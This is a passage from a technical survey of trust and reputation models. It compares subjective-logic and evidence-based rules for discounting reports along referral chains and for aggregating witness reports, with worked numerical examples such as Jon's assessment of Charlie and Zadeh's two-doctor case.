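For the last two rows, Wang and Singh print 0.46 and 0.70, but their integral gives 0.45 and 0.76. They caution against comparing the sizes of the numbers across the two approaches. The important difference is that Jøsang's certainty does not depend on the mix of good and bad experiences, while theirs falls as the mix becomes more even. In Yu and Singh's earlier model, only neutral experiences create uncertainty, so four experiences that are each clearly good or bad always give a certainty of 1.

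Under Wang and Singh's measure, new evidence can make A less certain. One good experience gives a certainty of 0.25, and a bad one after it lowers that to 0.19. They plot ten bad experiences followed by ten good ones, in which certainty climbs to 0.72 and then drops, ending at about 0.56. They find this natural because conflicting evidence can shake one's beliefs.

Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, use uncertainty to measure only a lack of evidence. In their account, it can only fall as experiences accumulate, provided old evidence keeps its value. They measure conflict separately, as dissonance. When experiences are simply good or bad, dissonance is twice the smaller of b and d. With W = 2, four bad experiences give an uncertainty of 0.33 and a dissonance of 0, while two good and two bad experiences give the same uncertainty but a dissonance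 of 0.67.

The beta distribution partly supports Wang and Singh. The standard deviation of x is 0.14 after four bad experiences and 0.19 after two good and two bad, so A does know less about x after a mixed record. Wang and Singh also complain that Jøsang does not justify the formula for certainty mathematically. The version with W = 2 does have a justification, because u is exactly the weight on the base rate.

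But a mixed record doesn't always mean that A is missing something. A carrier that loses half its crates will have an evenly mixed record however long A watches it. After 50 good and 50 bad shipments, x is very probably between 0.4 and 0.6, and A knows quite well that P is unreliable. Wang and Singh's certainty approaches 1 as such a record grows, so the two sides disagree mainly about short records.

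Neither map loses information, because both are reversible. Four bad experiences and eighteen experiences split evenly between good and bad both have a certainty of 0.54 under Wang and Singh's measure, but A can tell them apart by their belief and disbelief. The choice of map matters when A acts on certainty directly, for example by asking more witnesses until certainty passes some threshold. If certainty is low because evidence is scarce, more witnesses are the obvious remedy. If it is low because the reports conflict, A may do better to find out why. P may have got worse recently, it may favour some customers, or a witness may be lying. With separate measures of uncertainty and dissonance, A can tell directly which remedy fits, which seems a good reason to prefer them for decisions of this kind.

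Wang and Singh tested their method on the ratings of five Amazon sellers. They predicted each new rating from the earlier ones, using the average so far, Jøsang's b, or their own b. Their b had the smallest average error for all five sellers, and Jøsang's had the largest. For seller A the errors were 0.388 for their b, 0.473 for the average and 0.557 for Jøsang's b. These results are hard to reconcile with the formulas. Both versions of b are the average multiplied by a certainty, and Wang and Singh's certainty is always lower than Jøsang's. Jøsang's prediction therefore always lies between the other two and should rarely be the worst of the three. The experiment may have computed something other than what the paper describes. It is also a weak test of how to treat conflicting evidence, since Wang and Singh note that the ratings were mostly high. In addition, b was never meant as a forecast,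 and Jøsang uses b + au for that purpose.

Neither approach distinguishes consistently mediocre service from erratic service. A hundred three-star ratings become the evidence pair (50, 50), and so do fifty five-star ratings combined with fifty one-star ratings. If customers count a late delivery as half good, a carrier that is always a day late will look the same as one that loses every second crate.

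## Concatenation: discounting a report by trust in its source

A witness may be careless, biased or dishonest, so A has to decide how much weight to give the witness's report. Researchers have proposed several formulas for concatenation, which differ most in how they treat sources that A barely trusts.

Wang and Singh give a small example that shows the differences. Jon wants to know about a provider, Charlie. Alice has had 8 good and 2 bad dealings with Charlie, and Bob has had 1 good and 4 bad. Jon's opinion of Alice as a source is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and his opinion of Bob is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), so he trusts Bob's reports much more than Alice's.

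### Multiplying two ratings

The oldest rule multiplies the trust values along the chain. If Alice trusts Bob at 0.8 and Bob trusts Charlie at 0.7, Alice trusts Charlie at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Hang and colleagues trace this rule to the earliest work on propagation, and Victor (2010), in *Trust Networks for Recommender Systems*, describes it as the standard choice when a system records trust but not distrust. The rule is simple, and trust falls with every link, as most people expect.

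The rule goes wrong when A has little trust in the source. The standard estimate for Charlie is 0.75 from Alice's record and 0.29 from Bob's. If Jon multiplies these by his trust in each source, 0.2 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob, he gets 0.15 and 0.26, so Alice's praise gives Charlie a lower score than Bob's complaints do. Jon can't tell from the product alone whether Charlie is bad or whether he has learned very little about Charlie. The product would be a correct probability only if Charlie always failed when the source was unreliable.

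### Opinion discounting

An opinion has somewhere else to put the lost weight. Let (b₁, d₁, u₁) be A's opinion of the source and (b₂, d₂, u₂) the source's opinion of P. The usual rule, which Wang and Singh took from Jøsang in 2006, is

(b₁, d₁, u₁) ⊗ (b₂, d₂, u₂) = (b₁b₂, b₁d₂, 1 − b₁b₂ − b₁d₂)

The last term equals d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂. A's uncertainty about P therefore includes all of A's disbelief in the source and uncertainty about it, plus a share of the source's uncertainty about P. This is the cautious rule for distrusted referrers, under which A's disbelief in the source never turns into disbelief in P.

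Under Wang and Singh's map from evidence to opinions, Alice's record becomes (0.42, 0.10, 0.48). Jon multiplies the belief and disbelief by 0.2 and gets (0.084, 0.020, 0.896). Bob's record becomes (0.08, 0.33, 0.59), and multiplying by 0.9 gives (0.072, 0.297, 0.631). Converting both results back to evidence gives (0.43, 0.11) from Alice and (0.78, 3.13) from Bob. Alice's ten dealings now count as about half of one, while Bob's five count as nearly four. Discounting reduces the amount of evidence in each report but leaves the share of good experiences at 0.8 in Alice's and 0.2 in Bob's.

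The map affects the result. With Jøsang's map, the same steps leave (0.32, 0.08) from Alice and (0.72, 2.88) from Bob.

The length of the report also matters. Under Jøsang's map, a report of n experiences from a source that A believes at b₁ keeps this fraction of its evidence:

2b₁ / (2 + (1 − b₁)n)

For Alice's report the fraction is 0.4/10, or 0.04, so Jon keeps 0.40 of a dealing in total. If she had reported 80 good and 20 bad dealings, the fraction would have been 0.4/82, and he would have kept 0.49. Ten times as much evidence adds little, because there is a ceiling on what a distrusted source can contribute. Škorić and colleagues regard this as a defect. They think the share of a source's evidence that gets through should depend on trust in the source, not on the amount of evidence.

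### Giving strangers the benefit of the doubt

Opinion discounting gives a complete stranger, with the opinion (0, 0, 1), the same weight as a proven liar, namely zero. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, use a variant that separates them. It replaces b₁ with A's expected trust in the source,

P₁ = b₁ + a·u₁

where a is the base rate for a source being reliable. The new opinion is (P₁b₂, P₁d₂, 1 − P₁b₂ − P₁d₂). In their example, A's opinion of the source is (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) with a base rate of 0.75, so P₁ is 0.50. A source's opinion of (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) then becomes (0.225, 0.175, 0.60). Opinion discounting would have used a weight of 0.20 and left much more uncertainty.

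With a base rate of ½, Jon's weights are 0.45 for Alice and 0.925 for Bob. Under Jøsang's map, the discounted evidence is (0.96, 0.24) from Alice and (0.78, 3.12) from Bob. Alice's contribution triples because half of Jon's opinion of her is uncertainty, and the variant adds half of that uncertainty to her weight.

A stranger's report now gets a weight of *a*, the base rate. A high base rate is reasonable inside a firm where everyone knows roughly who the staff are, but ½ looks generous in an open market where anyone can register. Bhuiyan, Jøsang and Xu, in *An analysis of trust transitivity taking base rate into account*, study discounting with and without the base rate. They hold that trust is a human mental phenomenon, so transitivity has no objective form and several interpretations are legitimate.

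### Discounting the evidence

Hang and colleagues multiply the evidence instead of the opinion. In CertProp, their propagation method, a report of (r₂, s₂) from a source that A believes at b₁ becomes

(b₁r₂, b₁s₂)

Jon keeps (1.6, 0.4) from Alice and (0.9, 3.6) from Bob. This is a fixed share of each report, however long the report is.

Škorić and colleagues put this idea in a general form. They let g be any function that turns A's opinion of the source into a number from 0 to 1, and they multiply the reported evidence by that number. A negative g would produce negative amounts of evidence, and a g above 1 would create evidence out of nothing. In terms of opinions, the result is

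(g·b₂, g·d₂, u₂) / (g·(b₂ + d₂) + u₂)

They suggest that g should approach 1 for a fully believed source and 0 for a fully disbelieved one, and otherwise leave the choice open. CertProp's rule is the case g = b₁. Other candidates are the square root of b₁, which discounts weak sources less, and the expected trust b₁ + a·u₁, which gives strangers some weight. A fourth sets g to p/θ, where p is the amount of good evidence about the source and θ is a constant larger than any p in the network. Under Jøsang's map, Jon's opinions correspond to 0.8 good experiences of Alice as a source and 36 of Bob, so with θ = 40 their weights are 0.02 and 0.9.

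| Rule | From Alice's (8, 2) | From Bob's (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion discounting, Wang and Singh's map | (0.43, 0.11) | (0.78, 3.13) |
| Opinion discounting, Jøsang's map | (0.32, 0.08) | (0.72, 2.88) |
| Expected trust, Jøsang's map | (0.96, 0.24) | (0.78, 3.12) |
| Evidence discounting, g = b₁ | (1.60, 0.40) | (0.90, 3.60) |
| Evidence discounting, g = √b₁ | (3.58, 0.89) | (0.95, 3.79) |
| Evidence discounting, g = b₁ + u₁/2 | (3.60, 0.90) | (0.93, 3.70) |
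| Evidence discounting, g = p/40 | (0.16, 0.04) | (0.90, 3.60) |

The rules give nearly the same result for Bob, whose report is short and whom Jon trusts. They count between 0.2 and 4.5 of the ten dealings Alice reports.

Škorić and colleagues prove that no choice of g reproduces opinion discounting, because the fraction of evidence that survives opinion discounting depends on the report as well as on the source. Jon's 0.2 also means something different in each approach. Opinion discounting fits a doubt about the whole report, where Alice is either a good source or a worthless one and Jon gives the first possibility little weight. Evidence discounting fits a doubt about each entry, as if Alice recorded a fifth of her dealings properly and the rest of her entries were uninformative. If Alice reports 1,000 good dealings and no bad ones, evidence discounting leaves Jon with 200, and his belief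 in Charlie is 0.99 although his belief in Alice is 0.2. That is reasonable if her errors are separate slips. It is hard to defend if Jon suspects her of working for Charlie, because then all 1,000 entries are suspect for the same reason. Doubts about a source probably more often concern the whole report.

Evidence discounting has the practical advantage, however, that A can merge two reports from one source before or after discounting them and get the same result, because aggregation adds evidence.

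### Does the order of calculation matter?

On a path A → B → D → P, agents can discount D's report on P in two orders. Starting from the far end, B discounts the report by its trust in D, and A discounts the result by its trust in B. Starting from the near end, A uses B's evidence about D to work out how far to trust D, then discounts D's report by that trust. Both orders give the same result if concatenation is associative.

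Opinion discounting is associative. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the beliefs along the path and d₃ is D's disbelief in P, the final belief is b₁b₂b₃ and the final disbelief is b₁b₂d₃, whichever pair of opinions is combined first. The remainder is uncertainty. The argument doesn't use evidence, so it holds for any map from evidence to opinions.

Evidence discounting is not associative. Suppose A's belief in B is 0.5, and B has had 8 good and 2 bad experiences with D's reports. Under Jøsang's map, B's belief in D is 8/12, or 0.67.

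- From the far end, the weight on D's report is 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33.
- From the near end, A halves B's evidence about D to (4, 1). A's belief in D is then 4/7, and the weight on D's report is 0.57.

If D reports 24 good and 6 bad shipments, A ends up with either (8, 2) or (13.7, 3.4) from the same facts. Under Wang and Singh's map, which CertProp uses, the two weights are 0.21 and 0.33.

The gap arises because belief falls more slowly than evidence. Cutting ten experiences of D to five lowers A's belief in D only from 0.67 to 0.57, because five experiences are still enough for a fairly definite view.

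Weighting opinions by expected trust has a similar problem. Calculating from the near end of the chain rather than the far end always increases the weight of D's report by a(1 − P₁), where P₁ is A's expected trust in B. This happens because at each step the rule turns some of A's distrust of B into uncertainty about D, then counts part of that uncertainty in D's favour.

### Why no bounded weight can repair evidence discounting

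No useful choice of g can remove the discrepancy. Let x be A's evidence about B, y be B's evidence about D, and λy be the pair y with both numbers multiplied by λ.

1. From the far end, the weight on D's report is g(x)·g(y).
2. From the near end, A holds the evidence g(x)·y about D, so the weight is g(g(x)·y).
3. Write λ for g(x). The two weights are equal only if g(λy) = λg(y).
4. This must hold for every evidence pair, including y/λ. Substituting y/λ for y gives g(y) = λg(y/λ), so g(y/λ) = g(y)/λ.
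5. Repeating the step n times gives g(y/λⁿ) = g(y)/λⁿ.

If A trusts B partially, λ lies between 0 and 1, and the right-hand side grows without limit as n increases, provided g(y) is above 0. Choosing y = x always satisfies this condition, so g must exceed any bound, including 1, given enough evidence about a source.

The only bounded exceptions are weights that are always exactly 0 or 1, and are 0 when A has no evidence about the source. For example, A could accept reports in full from sources in which its belief is above 0.5 and ignore all others. This rule is associative, but it never partially discounts a report.

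Škorić and colleagues acknowledge that their general operator is not associative, but prove that it becomes associative with g = p/θ. This weight satisfies step 3 because halving the evidence halves p. It has no upper bound, so θ must be larger than any p in the network to keep the weight below 1. Everyone therefore has to agree on θ, and a single very active agent can force it up and reduce everyone else's weight. The weight also does not depend on bad evidence, so a source with 36 good and 1,000 bad reports behind it counts as much as one with 36 good and 2 bad. Škorić and colleagues object to this themselves and do not claim that p/θ is the right choice.

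### Whether the direction of evidence fixes the order

In reply to the general problem, they argue that associativity isn't needed because evidence moves along a chain in one direction, which determines the order of the operations.

Evidence about P travels from D to A, whichever end of the chain the calculation starts from. Škorić and colleagues start at A's end because they assume that all agents publish their opinions, so A can read B's opinion of D and D's opinion of P directly. They note in a footnote that the opposite order applies if agents communicate only along the links of the network. Victor assumes that they do. Without a central authority, each agent knows only the trust scores it has issued itself. It must therefore combine its score for the next agent with the result that agent sends back, so the calculation starts at the far end.

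CertProp has no fixed order of combination either. Hang and colleagues describe merging from the witnesses back to the asking agent. But when several routes lead to one witness, their formula first joins the edges from the asking agent to the witness, then applies the result to the witness's report.

Part of the gap between 0.33 and 0.57 is justified. If B carries D's report to A, a careless B can distort the report itself, so A should discount it more. If A gets the report directly from D, as in Yu and Singh's search, B's carelessness affects only what A knows about D, and calculating from the near end is appropriate.

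But evidence discounting from the near end also lets a distrusted referrer gain influence by claiming a lot of evidence. Suppose A believes B at only 0.01, and B claims a million good experiences of D. Working from the near end, A keeps 10,000 of them, believes D at 0.9998, and accepts nearly everything D reports. Working from the far end, A can't give D's report a weight above 0.01. Opinion discounting keeps the weight under 0.01 in both orders. An agent that discounts evidence from the near end therefore needs some other limit on how much evidence a referrer can claim.

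### How trust fades along a chain

Victor uses the term trust decay for the intuition that a provider four steps away deserves less trust, or a less certain opinion, than one two steps away. Multiplying six ratings of 0.8 gives 0.26, which looks like a bad rating for the provider. If each link is instead the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2), opinion discounting also gives a belief of 0.26, but with no disbelief, and with a base rate of ½ the estimate for the provider is 0.63. A long chain of good reports therefore leaves A's estimate only a little above the base rate.

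The opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2) corresponds to 8 good experiences and no bad ones under Jøsang's map. For chains in which every edge has that record, including the witness's edge to the provider, A ends up with the following numbers of good experiences:

| Edges in the chain | Opinion discounting | Evidence discounting from the far end | Evidence discounting from the near end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
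| 4 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 6.0 |

In the last column, decay stops almost at once. If A holds e good experiences of one agent on the chain, its belief in that agent is e/(e + 2), and it keeps 8e/(e + 2) experiences of the next. At e = 6 this is again 6, so further links would not reduce it. In general, if every edge has n > 2 good experiences, the result settles at n − 2. Škorić and colleagues tested their rule on a small network where every edge had 10,000 good experiences, and the asking agent kept 9,998. They count this as a success, since nobody in the network had any reason for doubt. Opinion discounting left about 2,000, and they regard the rest as lost evidence.

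This is reasonable for 10,000 experiences on every edge, but much less reasonable for 8. A weak link early in the chain also has little effect on how much evidence A keeps. Another of their tests has a six-edge route with these records, starting from the asking agent: (400, 300), (10, 5), (500, 0), (500, 0), (5, 5) and, from the witness, (10, 90). The first two referrers are mediocre. Applied from the near end, evidence discounting keeps 42% of the witness's evidence, almost exactly what A would keep if it completely trusted everyone before the last referrer. Applied from the far end, it keeps 14%, and opinion discounting keeps 0.3%.

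None of these figures seems right for every purpose. Opinion discounting reduces 100 observations to less than a third of one observation, which is severe for a chain with two referrers whose records are over 55% good and one whose record is even. Evidence discounting from the near end in effect applies no penalty for the two mediocre referrers. Evidence discounting from the far end is the only one of the three that penalizes every weak link and still gives the witness's report noticeable weight.

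Many systems limit the chain instead of relying on the formula to weaken it. Victor lists several methods. Jennifer Golbeck uses only the shortest paths. Cai-Nicolas Ziegler applies a spreading factor that reduces trust at each step. Paolo Massa, who treats trust as either present or absent, sets a maximum chain length and lowers the result as the chain approaches it. Hang and colleagues search to a depth of seven, which was enough to find a path between every connected pair in their data.

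Limiting chains to a few steps excludes fewer people than one might expect. Victor cites an estimate that users of Epinions, a consumer review site, directly trusted an average of only 1.7 people out of more than 100,000. But Epinions and several other trust networks have the small-world property, meaning that a few steps connect most pairs of members. Jøsang and colleagues also consider the value of long chains debatable, because we can only learn how trust passes along a chain by observing people, who pass it on in their own ways.

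### Other families, and what they do with distrust

Jøsang and colleagues also point out that there is no benchmark for checking a discounting formula. Researchers therefore often argue from requirements that any formula should meet.

Victor represents trust and distrust as two separate degrees from 0 to 1, which need not add up to 1. The pair (0, 0) represents total ignorance, and (1, 1) represents a contradiction. Victor proposes families of operators on these pairs and several requirements for the operators. Two of these are that better-informed inputs should never give a less-informed result, and that ignorance anywhere in the chain should make the result ignorance. Opinion discounting and CertProp's rule meet the second requirement, but expected trust does not, because it gives a stranger's report some weight.

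More trust in B can lower A's trust in P, and a concatenation rule should allow for this. Victor gives the example of a new colleague who tells you to distrust someone. At first you ignore the advice because you don't know the colleague, but once the colleague becomes a trusted friend, you follow it and trust the other person less.

It is less clear how to treat advice from someone you distrust. Victor asked 24 people to imagine a cinema where a passer-by passes on someone else's recommendation of a film. When they trusted the passer-by, everyone followed the passer-by's view of the recommender. When they distrusted the passer-by, only half answered consistently, split evenly between two patterns. Both groups distrusted a recommender whom the passer-by trusted. If the passer-by distrusted the recommender, one group trusted the recommender and the other ignored the advice. Neither group followed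 opinion discounting, which would mean always ignoring a distrusted passer-by. A quarter of all participants consistently ignored strangers. The study was far too small to settle the question, as Victor says, but it gives little support to a single formula for everyone.

Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, start from a military analyst who relies on sensors with a history of failures. They set three requirements:

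1. If the source is completely certain that something is true, A's opinion of it should equal A's opinion of the source.
2. If the source is completely uncertain, A should be too.
3. A's belief should never exceed its belief in the source.

Opinion discounting meets the second and third requirements but not the first. When the source is certain, it returns (b₁, 0, 1 − b₁) instead of (b₁, d₁, u₁), because it moves A's disbelief in the source into uncertainty. Evidence discounting does not meet the third requirement, as it did not when Jon believed in Charlie much more than in Alice.

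The simplest formula that meets all three, which they credit to an anonymous referee, is

(b₁b₂, d₂ + b₂d₁, u₂ + b₂u₁)

Under Jøsang's map, Alice's report becomes (0.13, 0.37, 0.50). With a base rate of ½, this gives an estimate of 0.38 for Charlie, although Alice's own record gives 0.75. Jon's doubts about Alice now count against Charlie because of the first requirement, which would suit a sensor that reports the opposite of the truth when it fails. Doubts about an incompetent witness, or about a sensor that gives random answers when it fails, would justify only uncertainty.

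Cerutti and colleagues reject the referee's formula as a general discount for another reason. If a source is certain that P is bad, the formula makes A certain too, however little A trusts the source. They instead treat an opinion as a point in a triangle whose corners are full belief, full disbelief and full uncertainty. They project the source's opinion into the part of the triangle where belief is no higher than b₁, A's belief in the source. Different projections give different operators, some of which add more uncertainty than others. In their simulations, one of these operators came closer to the truth than Jøsang's on both of their measures.

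Škorić and colleagues reject the first requirement. Complete certainty corresponds to infinite evidence under Jøsang's map, and any fixed fraction of infinite evidence is still infinite, so they conclude that A should become certain as well. This follows if discounting means keeping a share of the evidence. But an analyst who knows that a sensor often fails has good reason to remain uncertain even when the sensor reports with complete certainty. Under evidence discounting, the analyst's record of past failures would make no difference to such a report unless it reduced the weight to zero.

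## Aggregation: combining reports from independent paths

After discounting, A has one weakened report for each path and needs a single judgement of P. If the witnesses saw different shipments, A can add their evidence to get (r₁ + r₂, s₁ + s₂), as if one witness had seen all the shipments. Adding is unreliable when paths share a witness or a referrer, because A may count some evidence twice.

### Adding evidence

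Witnesses may send opinions instead of counts. Wang and Singh therefore have A map each opinion to its evidence pair, add the pairs, and map the total back to an opinion. With Jøsang's map, A can do all three steps at once, using a formula he named the consensus operator:

(b₁, d₁, u₁) ⊕ (b₂, d₂, u₂) = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁, d₁u₂ + d₂u₁, u₁u₂) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

It gives the same result as adding the evidence:

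1. The two reports contain 2b₁/u₁ and 2b₂/u₂ good experiences, which add up to 2(b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁u₂). The bad experiences add up in the same way, with d in place of b.
2. To turn the total into an opinion, A divides by the amount of evidence plus 2. Since b + d = 1 − u in each report, this comes to 2(u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)/(u₁u₂).
3. The factor 2/(u₁u₂) cancels, which leaves the formula.

The constant 2 cancels too, and Škorić and colleagues prove that the formula holds for any constant in the map. The formula does not hold for Wang and Singh's map, where A has to recover the evidence by binary search.

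Suppose A fully trusts both D and E. D's 69 good and 29 bad shipments give (0.69, 0.29, 0.02), and E's two good shipments give (0.5, 0, 0.5). The formula returns (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), which is the opinion for 71 good and 29 bad shipments. E's report barely changes the result because the formula multiplies each witness's belief by the other's uncertainty, and D's uncertainty is only 0.02.

Aggregation should be commutative and associative, and addition is both. Wang and Singh prove these properties for their version. Averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative, so the result can depend on the order in which reports arrive. If A averages each new rating with its current value, ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.525 in that order and 0.675 in the opposite order, because the last rating always counts for half. With addition, A can keep a running total and discard the separate reports.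 If A keeps them, it can later subtract one, for instance after catching a witness in a lie.

### What Jon concludes about Charlie

Jon can now finish his calculation. Alice reported 8 good and 2 bad dealings with Charlie, Bob reported 1 good and 4 bad, and Jon trusts Bob far more than Alice. Adding the discounted pairs gives these totals:

| How Jon discounts | Total evidence | Share of good | Estimate with base rate ½ |
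|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | (9, 6) | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Opinion discounting, Wang and Singh's map | (1.21, 3.24) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Opinion discounting, Jøsang's map | (1.04, 2.96) | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Evidence discounting, g = b₁ | (2.5, 4.0) | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Wang and Singh's own map gives Jon a belief of about 0.10, a disbelief of 0.26 and an uncertainty of 0.65. Jon leans toward distrusting Charlie, as Bob does, but the 15 reported dealings now count for only about four and a half.

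The combined share of good experiences is a mean of the shares in the two reports, 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by how much evidence remains from each after discounting. Every row uses the same aggregation step, so all the differences come from concatenation. With weights that discount the evidence less, such as the square root of b₁, Alice's ten dealings raise the share to about a half. Jon's decision could depend on which weight he chooses, and he has little to guide that choice.

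### Means and maxima

Older and simpler systems average the ratings or take the largest one. Golbeck, in *Semantic Web Interaction through Trust Network Recommender Systems*, describes a more careful average, used on FilmTrust, a website where people rate films and say how far they trust their friends' taste. To predict a user's rating of a film, the site uses an algorithm named TidalTrust and proceeds as follows:

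1. It looks for people who have rated the film among those the user trusts directly. If there are none, it looks one step further out, and repeats this until it finds some.
2. It computes a trust value for each rater at that distance.
3. It keeps only the raters with the highest trust value.
4. It averages their ratings, weighting each by the trust in the rater.

In Golbeck's example, Alice trusts Bob at 9 and Chuck at 3. Bob gives *Jaws* four stars and Chuck gives it two, so Alice's predicted rating is (9 × 4 + 3 × 2)/12 = 3.5 stars. The example illustrates only the last step, because the third step would exclude Chuck and make the prediction four stars. If all the remaining raters have the same trust value, the weighted mean equals the plain mean.

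In a weighted average, trust determines only how much each rater counts relative to the others. If Chuck were the only person to have rated *Jaws*, Alice's prediction would be two stars whether she trusted him at 3 or at 9. With evidence addition, a lone report from a barely trusted source would leave the estimate close to the base rate. The average also doesn't show how many ratings it is based on. This matters less for films than for freight, since Alice mainly wants to know what people with her tastes thought, and a poor prediction wastes only one evening.

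Victor, Cornelis and colleagues (2010), in *Practical Aggregation Operators for Gradual Trust and Distrust*, give two further cases against the plain mean. They use Victor's pairs of trust and distrust degrees, in which (0, 0) is ignorance and (1, 1) is contradiction. If one friend reports (t, d) and an equally trusted friend knows nothing, the mean halves both degrees, although the second friend has contributed no information. If one friend reports full trust, (1, 0), and the other full distrust, (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5), the same as if both friends thought the provider half trustworthy. Victor and colleagues prefer (1, 1), so that A can see the conflict.

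The maximum rule takes the larger trust degree and the larger distrust degree separately. Jon's two discounted opinions have (belief, disbelief) values of (0.084, 0.020) and (0.072, 0.297), so the rule gives (0.084, 0.297). Counting the same report twice doesn't change the result. But one liar who reports very high trust can set the trust degree, and no number of more moderate reports will lower it.

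As a compromise, Victor and colleagues propose ordered weighted averages. A sorts the trust degrees from highest to lowest and gives the most weight to the highest, then does the same for distrust with separate weights. One version counts the top half of the trust degrees but only the top quarter of the distrust degrees, because a few warnings may be enough to establish distrust. For example, A might receive the four reports (0.9, 0), (0.6, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.8). The weights on trust are 2/3 for the highest degree and 1/3 for the next, which gives 0.8. Only the highest distrust degree counts, which is also 0.8. The result, (0.8, 0.8), adds up to more than 1, which indicates a conflict. The mean, (0.475, 0.375), adds up to less than 1, so it doesn't show the conflict.

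These averages are not associative. With trust degrees of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, A gets 0.8 if it merges all three at once and 0.9 if it merges them two at a time, so it has to wait until the search is over before merging. The averages can also fall when trust rises. In an example from the paper, one source reports (1, 0) and three know nothing, which gives a trust degree of 1. If the three learn a little and report (0.1, 0), the result falls to 0.7, although every source now trusts the provider at least as much as before.

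### Witnesses who watched the same events

Suppose D and E watched the same ten crates at the same depot, and eight arrived intact. Each reports (8, 2). If A adds the reports, it gets (16, 4), and its opinion moves from (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) to (0.73, 0.18, 0.09). Certainty rises from 0.83 to 0.91, although A has learned nothing from the second report.

For such cases Jøsang, Costa and Blasch (2013), in *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion*, recommend averaging fusion, which takes the mean of the evidence instead of the sum:

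b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂), u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

Here the mean of (8, 2) and (8, 2) is (8, 2), and certainty stays at 0.83. Their example is a jury whose members all heard the same evidence, so adding jurors should not make the verdict more certain. If D and E had each watched a different ten crates, A should add the reports, and 0.91 would be the right certainty.

Averaging fusion has the defect that Victor and colleagues find in the plain mean. If E had seen nothing at the depot and reported (0, 0), the average would be (4, 1), and A would lose half of D's evidence. A should leave out such witnesses. Averaging fusion is also not associative, so A should add up all the reports before dividing by their number.

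Jøsang and colleagues argue that no merging rule is right for every situation, and suggest questions for choosing one. The first is whether merging two identical opinions should leave the opinion unchanged, as it should for the jury but not for witnesses with separate experience. Another is what to conclude when two reports totally conflict. If P's deliveries are sometimes good and sometimes bad, both reports can be right, and A can add or average them. If only one report can be right, they offer a rule that keeps the belief the two sources share and turns conflicting belief into uncertainty. In their example, one witness to the Kennedy murder is certain that Oswald did it and another is certain that he did not, so the rule leaves the analyst totally uncertain.

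This method needs an analyst who understands how the reports came about. Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, describe a shift over the past decade towards machine learning, including graph neural networks, which learn from data how to combine information from neighbouring nodes. Analysts then don't have to choose a rule by hand, but they need many examples with known answers.

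### Dempster's rule and the two doctors

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Yu and Singh used in their referral networks, merges reports by Dempster's rule. A multiplies each weight in one report by each weight in the other, discards the products in which the two reports contradict each other, and scales up the rest until they total 1.

Wang and Singh object to the rule with a well-known example from Lotfi Zadeh. Pete sees two doctors about a headache. Dawn gives meningitis 0.79, a brain tumour 0.20 and neither of these 0.01. Ed gives concussion 0.79, a brain tumour 0.20 and neither of these 0.01. The rule works out as follows:

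- Both doctors say tumour: 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04.
- Dawn says meningitis and Ed says neither of his two: 0.79 × 0.01 = 0.0079. Concussion gets the same amount from the opposite pairing.
- Both say neither: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
- All the other combinations are contradictions, and A discards them. They make up 94% of the total.

The tumour's share of what remains is 0.04/0.0559, or 0.72. Wang and Singh give 0.725, and the figure is 0.735 if "neither" means that the doctor has no opinion. All three figures make the tumour the most likely diagnosis, though both doctors thought it unlikely. Wang and Singh instead give each doctor the opinion (0.20, 0.79, 0.01) on whether Pete has a tumour, add the evidence, and report a belief of 0.21. The belief should be 0.20, since adding two identical reports doesn't change the ratio of belief to disbelief, but the tumour remains unlikely either way, as they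 argue.

The comparison is not quite fair, however, because Wang and Singh also changed the question. Their opinions merge meningitis and concussion into "not a tumour", so the doctors no longer disagree. Dempster's rule applied to the same two opinions puts the tumour at 0.06, lower than either doctor did. When the three diagnoses are kept separate, the tumour's figure is high because each doctor almost rules out the other's favourite diagnosis, leaving the tumour as the only one that neither rules out. That reasoning would be sound if both doctors were fully reliable, but Pete has good reason to doubt that they are, since two reliable doctors would hardly disagree so strongly. Most of the paradox disappears if he moves a tenth of each doctor's weight into uncertainty before merging, because Dempster's rule then gives the tumour 0.29, and meningitis and concussion 0.33 each.

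Jøsang and colleagues agree that Dempster's rule is better for combining constraints than for combining evidence. For example, two friends choosing a film might each list the ones they are willing to see. They watch a film that is on both lists, or stay at home if there is none. But the rule is wrong for estimating a carrier's success rate. Combining two reports of (8, 2) from separate shipments gives belief, disbelief and uncertainty of (0.857, 0.107, 0.036), which raises belief as a share of belief plus disbelief from 0.80 to 0.89. That share should stay at 0.80, because the witnesses together saw 16 good shipments out of 20.

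### Reports that conflict

Addition hides disagreement between witnesses, although it doesn't exaggerate agreement in this way. If one witness reports ten good shipments and another reports ten bad ones, the total is (10, 10), the same as if each had reported five good and five bad. Measures such as dissonance or Wang and Singh's certainty can show that the total is mixed, but not that the witnesses disagree. If ten of P's twenty shipments arrived intact and both witnesses had received the same quality of service, the chance that one of them got all ten good shipments would be about 1 in 92,000. The difference is therefore probably not due to chance, but A can notice it only by comparing the reports before adding them.

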